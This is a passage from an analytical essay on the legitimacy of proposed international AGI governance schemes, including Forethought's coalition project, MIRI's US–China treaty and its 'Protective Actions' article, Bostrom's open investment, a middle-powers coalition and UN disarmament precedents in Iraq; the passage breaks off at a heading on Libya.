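Intelsat worked this way, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and under these agreements its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% beyond the American share, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, this extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement.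 The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

The Americans gave up that power partly because of an earlier bargain. Everyone expected their technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms in return for a promise to renegotiate when Europe was stronger. With AGI, the American lead might grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Its allies would also have less leverage. The United States needed other countries to build or permit ground stations for its satellites, but it might not need anything from them for a superintelligence.

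Temporary rules are also poorly suited to irreversible decisions. If the project destroyed other countries' AI industries in its second year, permanent rules adopted in its fifth could not undo that. A treaty could forbid the project to use force against outsiders until the permanent rules were in place, except in an emergency defined in the treaty.

MacAskill's separate proposal for a convention would bring outsiders in earlier. He suggests that the United States commit now to pausing frontier AI development for one month when AI research begins to accelerate dramatically. An expert panel would decide when this had happened, using technical benchmarks to help. Other countries that also paused, and did not steal models or commit other aggression, could send delegates to help draft treaties. The topics would include limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the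 rights of digital beings.

China could attend if it met those conditions, so the convention would be open to more countries than the project's founders. But delegates could give input and raise objections without being able to block anything, and Forethought thinks the United States would probably still be "calling the shots".

MacAskill considers the objection that any treaties would be unenforceable because the United States would soon have all the power. He answers that it might keep its word voluntarily, or that the treaties could require further AI development to happen through an international project. The second answer is stronger if other countries gain some physical control during the month, for instance through encrypted models that no government can unlock alone. The plan would also fail if AI went from the threshold to superintelligence within days or weeks, though he thinks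 that very unlikely.

### A vote to stop India's project

Suppose India has stayed out of the project but is in good standing. Its government then starts a training run above the 10²⁷ limit without the project's permission. The American representative proposes that the project use its AI to disable the Indian data centre.

The board would first have to decide whether the attack is a major or an ordinary decision. Forethought lists enforcing the project's agreements and deploying a model as major decisions, but does not list attacking a non-member. The American representative could argue that India has signed no agreement for the project to enforce, and that the AI is already in use, so the attack involves no new deployment. If that argument succeeded, the attack would be an ordinary decision and the American votes alone could approve it. The draft treaty names no court to settle such a dispute.

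If the board treats the attack as a major decision, the result depends on whose shares carry votes. It is unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing does, because the proposal ties votes to equity but also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. It is also unknown how the 23% would be split between countries and companies, which cannot vote.

| Whose shares carry votes | Total | Two-thirds of total | Votes the US needs from others |
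|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that bought the 23% | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| Founders and countries that bought the 23% | 90 | 60 | 8 |
| Founders only, because companies bought the 23% | 67 | 44.7 | 0 |

The United States can block the attack in every case, because the others can never reach two-thirds without it. With 100 votes in total, the nine founders hold 67, just enough to approve the attack over the objections of every other country. If one typical ally voted no, the United States would need support from outside the founding group. If there were only 67 votes in total, it would not need any ally.

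The founders' separate agreement is therefore the most reliable check. It requires two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States would have to persuade five allies, and any four founders, such as Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand, could stop the attack. But this check is missing from the draft treaty. If the founders signed the draft as written and companies bought the 23%, the United States could approve the attack alone, even if it counted as a major decision.

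India could do very little. Its reserved equity would be about 1% of the total, which might carry no vote. The board could first vote to strip India of its good standing, because India had trained above the limit without permission. India would then lose its equity and, more importantly, the project's promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, just when it needed that promise. The draft gives India no right to a hearing or an appeal.

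India's freedom to join on public terms would help a defender of the project only if India had accepted those terms. Otherwise the nine founders are like the neighbours who met without you and voted to hire the plumber. If the Indian system were really about to kill everyone, the emergency might justify stopping it, and the vote would mainly be evidence that the threat was real.

The project would be easier to justify if it used only the penalty that Forethought actually sets out, cutting India off from AI-related trade. An embargo mostly relies on powers that governments already have at home. The Netherlands can refuse to sell chipmaking machines to India, and Japan can refuse to buy Indian AI products, without claiming any authority over Indians. An embargo can still do great harm, and it might come too late to stop a system that was nearly finished.

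### One member with most of the votes

The American veto means that the coalition could restrain any country except the United States, which is the most likely to build AGI first. If an American company secretly trained a dangerous model outside the project, the other eight founders could not authorize anyone to stop it.

The allies' votes may also be less independent than they look. Belfield points out that America's East Asian allies rely on it for defence against China, so they would find it hard to set up a rival project without the United States. The same dependence could affect how Japan and South Korea vote on stopping a Chinese data centre. If they voted with the United States, it would need the votes of only three more founders.

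Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks the likely alternative is American dominance without any allied votes. It also says the allies could get better terms by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. It suggests that they form their own coalition before negotiating, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

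These threats would be most useful before the allies signed. If the allies used them then to get the kill switches and the split encryption, they would have some power that did not depend on American good faith. A founder that could shut down the data centres might stop an attack it had failed to block through the board. Without those safeguards, the voting rules would protect the allies only as long as the United States chose to obey the rules.

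### China and everyone else

MacAskill describes his list of founders as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine countries have less than a tenth of the world's people. He would encourage China to join later, and he left Taiwan off the list partly to make that easier. But even if China bought all of the 23%, it could not block a major decision on its own. It would give up its independent frontier AI for a minority position in an American-led project, at least until the members negotiated permanent rules.

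Belfield would not invite China. In his view, a rival that cannot win the race has only three options: accept American dominance, make an agreement, or threaten increasingly forceful action. He hopes the allied project could make an agreement easier by letting rivals monitor its training runs, much as arms control treaties let countries inspect each other's missiles. Monitoring might reassure China about what the project was building, but it would not give China any say in how the project used it.

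Forethought argues that adding the rest of the world would gain relatively little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought adds that most beings whose interests matter will live in the future, and neither a coalition of democracies nor a global project represents them. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

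This may be a good argument that a coalition would make wiser decisions, since a broad group of democracies would probably consider many more points of view than one dictator. But it is a weak answer to the charge of usurpation, because people who are left out have no less claim to a say when a hundred million others already have one. The survey has the same limitation, since a Nigerian can admire strong leaders without agreeing to obey a board on which Nigeria has no seat.

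### Bostrom's open investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a project controlled by governments would be more representative than a company. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that one or more publicly traded companies build AGI and that people and governments everywhere buy their shares. Rival powers such as China could also invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. A company might reserve shares with far more votes for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it.

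Bostrom compares this with a national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1. A US government project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because nobody else would have any. He estimates that world share ownership is slightly less unequal, at around 0.90 to 0.92.

By the same measure, Forethought's division of equity scores roughly 0.6 to 0.85, depending on who buys the 23% and assuming each country's stake belongs equally to its people. So a coalition could spread ownership more widely than the stock market does. But the United States, with its 52%, would outvote everyone else on ordinary decisions. A company that limited each country to 20% would avoid that problem, though the United States would still regulate the company.

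Open investment also has the practical advantages of resembling what already happens and relying on property law that governments and courts have long used. Bostrom argues that it also creates a "dual veto", since both the company and the host government must favour an action before it goes ahead. In a national project, the government's approval would be enough.

Readers objected that the plan would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies, and some readers blamed these people for increasing the danger. One reader had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic for that reason. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily.

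Shareholders' consent is not enough to authorize a pivotal act, because shareholders can authorize a company to use its own property but not to destroy somebody else's. If they voted to disable every rival's chips, a farmer in Kenya with no shares would have consented no more than if a private laboratory had done it. The US government's approval would not change that. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but replies that they would probably have even less under most realistic alternatives. That is a reason to prefer his model for building AGI, but it does not give the company authority over people who own none of it.

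Another reader rejected the whole plan, arguing that most of humanity does not want superintelligence and has not consented to the risk. The same objection applies to Belfield's partnership and to Forethought's project. Even without attacking anyone, each could kill people in non-member countries if its AI went wrong. People in those countries might therefore want a say in whether anyone builds AGI, as well as in who builds it.

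## A treaty led by the United States and China that binds non-members

Belfield and Forethought both left China out of their founding groups, although it has the leading AI projects outside the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November 2025, instead proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to stop anyone, themselves included, from building superintelligence. Members could attack projects in countries that had never joined.

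Under the draft treaty, members would use sanctions, hackers and, as a last resort, aircraft against particular data centres. The draft would not authorize melting the world's chips. Members could not legally build an AI capable of that, and most chips would go on running existing AI systems under inspection. But the aim is the same as that of a pivotal act, and the people in those data centres could likewise question the attackers' right to act.

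### What the agreement would ban

The main rules would limit how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need permission, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine. By 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Companies could keep running those models but not train new ones on that scale. Members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a monitored site.

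The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so any unauthorized development beyond the training limits would count as an attempt to build one.

This presumption makes many projects possible targets. A thousand H100s, worth about $31 million at the same price, could pass the 10²⁴ limit in a month at 40% of their top speed. If a government outside the agreement did this to build better translation software for its own language, members would be entitled to assume it was trying to build superintelligence.

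### A council of two

Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, so either can block a decision. The Council appoints the head of a technical agency that tracks chips and updates the limits, and either country can veto the agency's decisions. Other members of the agreement may join the Council's debates if invited, but they have no vote.

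The United States and China, as the Council's two members, would also have powers inside every other treaty member's territory. Suppose Germany joins and a German university wants to train a model just above the 10²² limit, which would take about a week on 16 H100s. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, but German inspectors would have no such power over training in the United States or China.

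Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement. The Council must send proposed amendments to all members and explain them, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree. Other members can make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. Germany might therefore join an agreement that allows universities to keep small clusters of chips, and later find that the two governments had banned such clusters. It would have accepted this possibility when it signed, much as UN members accept that the Security Council can bind them, but UN members elect ten of the Security Council's fifteen members.

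MIRI's draft gives several reasons for having only two members on the Council. A pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did nothing about everyone else, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Any workable agreement therefore needs both countries, and they would dominate it under any voting rules. A small Council could also change the rules quickly as the technology changed. MIRI left room for other powerful countries to negotiate seats, although its 2026 summary describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" only these two countries.

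Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as Chinese territory. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement used for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it follows the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would have to follow rules that China could help change, without having a vote itself.

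These reasons explain why the United States and China could make the agreement work, but they do not give the two governments a right to decide for Germany or Taiwan. MIRI also compares the agreement with the alternative it expects, in which between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Two governments forbidding the technology would be less alarming than ten people using it. This is a good reason to prefer the agreement to the present race, but a country could accept that reason and still want a vote on the agreement.

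### What Article XII would permit

Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or about to start. The target may be a member, a non-member or a private group. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, a member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

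The Executive Council may recommend an attack, but any member may also decide on one alone and face a review later. The agreement is therefore a standing mandate that authorizes attacks in advance. This avoids a slow vote during an emergency, but it leaves each member to judge for itself whether there is an emergency. If 100 countries joined, 100 governments would have that power, and the most easily frightened of them might act first. More members make it more likely that at least one will attack, just as having many states to ask made it too easy for a laboratory to find a willing one.

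The draft presents all this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, adding that threats from superintelligence may be so large and fast that states have to act pre-emptively. But training a model is not an armed attack, and the United States and China could not solve this problem with a treaty, because the Charter overrides their other treaties. If nearly every state signed, that would be strong evidence that governments now understood self-defence more broadly, but the evidence would be much weaker if only two states signed, or even twenty.

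MIRI also argues that states were acting against threats to their security long before any modern treaty, and that Article XII acknowledges this. But Article XII cannot be what gives states the right to bomb a dangerous AI project, because they either have that right already or cannot create it through an agreement between two governments. The draft's precedents include Stuxnet, a reportedly American and Israeli cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the 2025 strikes on Iran. These cases are evidence that states will use force to stop a technology, but not that they have a right to.

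Protective Actions must also be necessary and proportionate, which would be a useful limit. In the law of self-defence, proportionality usually means using no more force than it takes to stop the attack. A member that could shut down a data centre by cutting its power supply should therefore not bomb the building.

Proportionality would restrain governments much less if they instead compared the deaths they caused with the deaths they expected to prevent. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A government that believed this figure could call a strike proportionate even if it killed a million people. At one chance in 10,000, the expected toll would still be 800,000. The draft sets no minimum probability and does not define "credible evidence", so the calculation would depend almost entirely on the attacker's own forecast. The draft requires attackers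 to minimise harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

Other limits are firmer. Members may not use a Protective Action to change a regime, take territory or pursue wider military goals, and they must stop once the threat has gone. At the start, or "as soon as security permits", the attacker must publish a statement that names the targets and the purpose and promises to stop when the target meets stated conditions. This goes beyond the UN Charter's duty to report to the Security Council. If the United States had published such conditions in June 2025, its new aims in the 2026 war with Iran would have been easier to challenge.

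In return, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as provocation, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. China, for instance, would promise to accept an American strike on a secret Chinese data centre if the strike met the conditions. The United States would promise to accept a Chinese strike on a secret project in Nevada on the same terms. It is doubtful that either would keep this promise, since the government under attack could deny that the strike was "measured".

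### Who would review an attack

The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions, demand that the attacker give up AI hardware, or even recommend Protective Actions against the attacker.

Suppose American bombers destroy a Brazilian data centre that turns out to have been forecasting the weather, and China wants the Council to condemn the attack. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not bar a member from judging its own case, so the United States could block the finding. If Britain had made the same mistake, it would have had no veto, and the United States and China could have punished it. The review could therefore restrain every country except the two with the most advanced AI and some of the strongest armed forces. Brazil could file a complaint only if it had joined the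 treaty. The draft does not require anyone to compensate Brazil.

A different version of the treaty would fix part of this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was meant for a world in which many governments had recognised the danger. Its Article XII is almost the same as the one in the later MIRI draft, but the institutions around it are very different.

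| | MIRI agreement | Book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| How it reviews an attack | By consensus | By majority |
| Who can block an amendment | The United States or China | Any member of the treaty |
| Who can launch a Protective Action | Any member | Any member |
| What vote non-members have | None | None |

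The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be much fairer to members such as Germany if its Council had fifteen members, none with a veto, and had to report on each attack to a conference in which every member had a vote. The Council could then rule against the United States. These changes would make little difference to a country that had refused to join, since any member could still attack it and it would still have no vote.

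### A country that never signed

France could be such a country. The French company Mistral has already trained models above the 10²⁴ limit. Suppose that France stays out of the agreement, Mistral trains a larger model, and a member sabotages Mistral's data centre, saying that France was violating Article IV.

France would answer that it cannot violate a treaty it never signed. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how treaties work, a treaty creates a duty for a non-party only if that state expressly accepts the duty in writing. The United States has never ratified the convention, but governments generally regard this rule as binding on all states. Article XII nevertheless covers any state acting "in violation of" the agreement's limits, "whether a Party or a non-Party", even though a non-party that has not accepted those limits has no duty to observe them.

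Under the same rule, the promise not to retaliate would not bind France. France, which has nuclear weapons, could respond with sanctions, its own cyberattack or, if it judged the sabotage to be an armed attack, force. The members' agreement not to treat the sabotage as an act of aggression would not make France any less likely to retaliate.

Members could, without France's consent, refuse to sell it chips, deny it access to their data centres and ban its AI services from their markets. Other treaties, such as trade agreements, might restrict these measures, but a country does not generally have a right to buy someone else's chips. Sabotage and bombing are different because France has a right not to be subjected to them and has not waived it.

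A ban could still bind France in other ways. If nearly all states obeyed it for years because they thought the law required them to, it could become customary law, which binds even states that never signed the treaty. France might be exempt if it objected from the start. The UN Security Council could also impose the ban, unless France or another permanent member vetoed it.

If a French laboratory were about to kill the human race, the danger would justify an attack with or without the agreement. The agreement could make a mistaken attack less likely by supplying inspectors, shared intelligence and a rule that sanctions be tried first, but it would not count as consent from France, which had refused.

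Article XII would do more to justify force between members, because a country can agree in advance to let others use force on its territory. The African Union's members did something like this in 2000, when they gave the Union a right to intervene in any of them to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about the limits of such consent, especially if the government objects when the troops arrive. The African treaty requires a decision by an assembly of all members, including the one that the Union might invade, whereas MIRI's draft would let one member attack another on its own judgement.

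### Leaving the agreement

Article XV allows a member to withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give a year's notice and, during that year, either transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control or make them permanently unusable. For South Korea, that would mean dismantling its most important export industry. A country that has withdrawn could still be the target of a Protective Action if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

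MIRI wanted to avoid repeating what happened with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The draft cites the sanctions that followed as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the UN Security Council imposed those sanctions, and North Korea was still a UN member. The sanctions are therefore a precedent for the Council's authority over UN members, and do not establish that the remaining parties to a treaty keep any authority over a state that leaves it.

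Strict withdrawal terms are easier to defend than an attack on a country that never joined, because a member such as South Korea would have read and accepted Article XV when it signed. But Article XIV lets the United States and China change the treaty's purpose after other countries have joined. If they did, a member that objected could leave only by giving up the technology it might need to defend itself against them. Letting members keep the terms they had signed, unless they accepted an amendment, would solve this, but it would also slow the Council down, which MIRI was trying to avoid.

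One reader of the proposal called regulating non-members politically wild and asked why a superpower would join an arrangement from which it could never take its power back. A defender replied that the draft was meant for a world in which at least some leaders were already very worried about superintelligence. In that world, countries could join and have access to chips, or stay out, go without chips and risk attack. The defender had little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate them heavily.

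### Why MIRI would act before everyone joins

MIRI's main reason for binding non-members is that one reckless project anywhere could be enough to kill everyone. Universal membership would be safer, but waiting for it would let any one country block the treaty and put the rest of the world at risk. MIRI also points out that a partial pause could be worse than none in some respects, since the cautious countries would stop while the reckless ones continued. Researchers could move abroad, and companies could hide work in countries without inspections. If members saw an outsider getting close, they might abandon the agreement and start racing again.

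MIRI thinks a partial coalition could prevent this because so few companies can make AI chips. American companies design most of the chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. If the United States, China and their close allies controlled these supplies, outsiders would struggle to replace chips as they wore out. Members could offer newcomers supervised access to computing, and the richer ones would help poorer countries pay for inspections. MIRI hopes these incentives would bring in most countries in stages, without an attack on anyone.

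This makes the agreement less coercive than it might seem from Article XII. It also makes the chip controls important to the agreement's legitimacy, because the better they worked, the less often members would have to use force on people who had not consented.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a coalition led by the United States and China to wartime alliances. Britain and the United States fought Nazi Germany alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. The paper argues that the United States and China could also set aside their rivalry if they understood the threat. MIRI does not think deterrence would be enough, because some people are so drawn to the promise of superintelligence that no threat would stop them. The coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence.

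The history supports the claim that enemies can work together, but it also shows what may happen to countries outside the alliance. In August 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran, partly to secure a supply route, and the shah gave up his throne the next month. The invasion may have helped defeat Hitler, but Iran had attacked neither country.

### Middle powers against the superpowers

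The United States and China may refuse to lead a coalition of this kind. In 2025 two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed that middle powers start one without them. Middle powers are countries with some global influence but little chance of building superintelligence first. The organisations argue that without a coalition, middle powers can only ally with a superpower and hope that it neither loses control of its AI nor later stops respecting their independence. They call this the "Vassal's Wager".

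The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would pass both thresholds, with roughly 21% of output and 23% of population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. Penalties would grow from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation as an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research. Members would impose these penalties simultaneously so that no single country faced all the retaliation. The treaty would treat the most dangerous research as a threat equivalent to an armed attack, which members could answer in self-defence.

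The plan is for countries to lose more by staying outside as the coalition grows. Eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other, and both would then accept verified limits like those MIRI proposes.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the proposal honestly describes what stopping the superpowers would take, but thinks middle powers could not be persuaded to adopt it. They would be committing everything to a global mission with no way to back out, and any member that defected would gain a great deal. He thinks their governments are too worried about their own economies and security to take such a risk for the world's benefit.

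Other critics argued that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses to build superintelligence if they believed it was two to five years away. The United States could also make separate offers and threats to individual members until the coalition fell apart. One answer was that the treaty could include heavy penalties for defecting, and that economic pressure might slow the superpowers' projects enough for middle powers to prepare military deterrence. The defender conceded that none of this would work unless member governments were deeply convinced that superintelligence threatened them. A government that expected a superpower's AI to end its country's independence, even if everything went well, would be hard to bribe.

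That reply depends on a conviction that few governments have shown. The critics are probably right that the coalition could not form today, but that has little bearing on what it would have a right to do if it did.

Leicht's most telling objection on that question is that Americans would see foreign safety campaigners as trying to regulate their economy by "sneaking past the US electorate". Americans would then be the outsiders charging usurpation, because they would have no more say in a decision by the European Union and India than Iranians have in a vote in Congress. The middle powers could reply that nobody asked Indians before American companies started building something that might kill them. Both complaints are reasonable, but neither gives either side a right to govern the other.

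### Which signatures matter most

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so in a treaty between them, each would mainly be promising to restrain itself, with the other checking. If the European Union and India shut down the same projects by force, they would be imposing their decision on two countries that had refused it. The United States and China represent about 22% of the world's people, almost the same share as the European Union and India, so the two proposals would be about equally legitimate if legitimacy depended only on how many people a coalition represented.

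The signature of a project's host country therefore weakens the charge that an attack on the project is usurpation more than the signatures of many other countries do. A strike on Mistral would lack French consent if 190 states signed the treaty but France did not, whereas if only the United States, China and France signed, France would at least have agreed to the rules under which the strike took place.

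Other countries' signatures still matter. A larger membership gives more governments a say in the decision, and under the rules in the book's treaty they could outvote a government that wanted to attack. The agreement also affects many countries that have no frontier projects to bomb. Kenyans, for example, might lose medical advances that better AI would have brought, and they would share the consequences if a strike started a war between nuclear powers. Kenya's own consent would answer its objection to these harms, and France cannot consent on its behalf.

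A worldwide pivotal act would target every country that owned chips, so there would be almost no distinction between target states and other members. A treaty between the United States and China would provide the consent of only two of the targeted countries.

Consent also has to be free, and Article XII could undermine that freedom. A country that joins because members will otherwise refuse to sell it chips has accepted a hard bargain, but joining because they might bomb its data centres is closer to Locke's example of a promise made at sword-point. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state concluded it because of a threat of force that violated the principles of the UN Charter. If Article XII's threat against non-members is unlawful, a state that signed to escape it could argue that it never validly joined.

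## A body with a UN mandate: disarming Iraq, and Libya in 2011

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but every UN member has promised in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Brazil could stay out of MIRI's agreement, but it could not lawfully ignore a Council order to close a data centre. In 1991 the Council used this power to pass resolutions requiring Iraq to give up its most dangerous weapons, and it created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited those resolutions to justify invading Iraq.

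### Resolutions 678 and 687

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 29 November the UN Security Council passed Resolution 678 by 12 votes to 2, with Cuba and Yemen against and China abstaining. The resolution gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave. After that, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to enforce the Council's earlier demands and "to restore international peace and security in the area". They had to keep the Council informed, but the resolution set no end date and put no UN commander in charge. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait by the end of February.

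After Yemen voted no, an American diplomat told its ambassador that it would be the most expensive "no" he ever cast, and the United States soon cut its aid to Yemen. Council members may vote as they like, but the poorer ones can't always afford to lose aid over a vote.

The Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which passed on 3 April by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to declare what it had within 15 days and accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and of any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. The IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme and UNSCOM with the rest. According to the UN, Iraq accepted by letter on 6 April, protesting that it had no other choice.

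The mandate did not depend on Iraq's letter, even if the letter sounds like Locke's promise at sword-point. Iraq had joined the UN in 1945 and so had already agreed to obey the Council. It had also started the war, and Locke gave the victor in a just war power over those who had joined in the aggression. Saddam Hussein's government therefore had little basis for calling the inspectors usurpers. Ordinary Iraqis had a better complaint, because they had not chosen to invade Kuwait, yet the Council kept severe trade sanctions on the whole country until Iraq disarmed.

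### What UNSCOM could do

UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site in Iraq without warning, copy documents, question officials and take samples. They could also seize and destroy banned weapons. Governments lent the commission most of its experts and equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, reported to the Council through the UN Secretary-General.

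Over two years, about 100 experts from 23 countries oversaw the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and over 28,000 chemical munitions, according to *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. UN News' *Iraq* reports that UNSCOM also destroyed missiles, launchers and a germ warfare complex.

Iraq resisted the inspections throughout. In September 1991 its soldiers kept a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team had found papers about the nuclear programme. Iraq also hid its production of biological weapons until 1995. An assessment quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, an official investigation of the 2003 war, credited the inspectors with "a valuable record of achievement" but said significant uncertainties remained at the end of 1998.

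That uncertainty arose partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept few records, so UNSCOM could not tell whether the missing weapons were destroyed or hidden. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, many "Iraq watchers" believed before the invasion that Iraq had kept developing such weapons. The inspectors had in fact succeeded, though they could not prove it. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had itself destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

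Disarmament would be even harder to prove for AI. Inspectors can count chips, which are bulky and come from a few factories, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a one-terabyte drive the size of a wallet. A government that had deleted such a model could not show that no copy survived, and a suspicious executor could keep claiming that the danger remained.

### Spying, and the end of UNSCOM

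UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own, so it relied on governments that did. By 1996 its inspectors were using eavesdropping equipment to learn how Iraq hid its weapons. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it turned out to be partly right. In early 1999 American newspapers, citing US officials, reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to listen in on Iraq's armed forces, partly without UNSCOM's knowledge.

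The Council had authorized a search for weapons, but what the Americans overheard could also help them choose bombing targets or weaken Saddam's hold on power, which it had not authorized. An AI inspectorate would face the same temptation to use what it learned for other purposes, since its staff would see secret models, chip designs and weaknesses in computer security. It might also have to borrow its best tools from an American or Chinese developer. If the UN asked a laboratory's AI to carry out a pivotal act on its behalf, the act would have international authorization, but one company would have trained the AI and one government could still influence it.

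American policy also weakened Iraq's reasons to cooperate. Under Resolution 687 the ban on Iraqi oil exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But in 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The United States wanted Saddam out of power, and it could use its veto to keep the sanctions in place whatever the inspectors found.

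Iraq stopped cooperating during 1998. On 15 December Richard Butler, the Australian who had replaced Ekéus, reported that the inspectors could not do their work. UNSCOM's inspectors left for good the next day, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing without asking the Council for a new resolution, while it was still discussing Butler's report.

A year later the Council replaced it with a commission whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. The commission built a roster of 350 experts from more than 50 countries, and its final report urged governments to preserve the experts' skills, according to UN News. The Council closed the commission in 2007. An inspectorate for AI would need different experts, but it could copy the rule that staff work for the inspecting body and not for governments.

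### The revival argument of 2003

In November 2002 the Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq. Four months later the United States and Britain decided to invade. Britain relied on an argument that the Council had already given permission, and the United States made a similar one:

1. Resolution 678 authorized force to restore peace in the area, and the Council never repealed it.
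2. The ceasefire in Resolution 687 suspended that authority but did not end it.
3. The ceasefire depended on Iraq's disarming, so a serious violation, or "material breach", could revive the authority.
4. In Resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply.
5. Iraq did not take that opportunity, so the authority to use force revived.

There was some precedent for the argument that Iraq's breaches revived the Security Council's earlier authorization of force, Resolution 678. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993, after the Council's president had declared it in breach, and the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said they had a mandate under that resolution. On 7 March 2003 Peter Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, told Prime Minister Tony Blair that a reasonable case could be made that the authorization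 had been revived, but that a new resolution would be the safest legal course. Ten days later he told Parliament that the war would be lawful, without mentioning his doubts.

Most international lawyers disagreed with him. Resolution 678 had given authority to states helping Kuwait, and Kuwait had been free for twelve years. Resolution 687 left it to the Council to decide on any further steps, so individual members could not decide for themselves. Under Resolution 1441, inspectors were to report new violations to the Council, which would meet to consider them. The American ambassador had assured the other members that the text contained no "hidden triggers". Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior lawyer at the British Foreign Office, resigned over the war, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called it illegal in 2004.

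The allies' own conduct also counted against them. With Spain, they had asked the Council for a second resolution, but only Bulgaria openly joined them. That gave them four of the nine votes they needed, and France and Russia were threatening vetoes. They withdrew the draft on 17 March and invaded three days later, relying on authorization they said the Council had given twelve years earlier.

The unanimous vote for Resolution 1441 had concealed this disagreement. France and Russia thought that only the Council could decide how to respond to a violation, while the United States thought it could decide on its own. A clearer text would probably have lost votes on one side or the other. Governments drafting a mandate about AI would face the same pressure to agree on ambiguous wording, and the executor could then act on its own interpretation.

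### Libya

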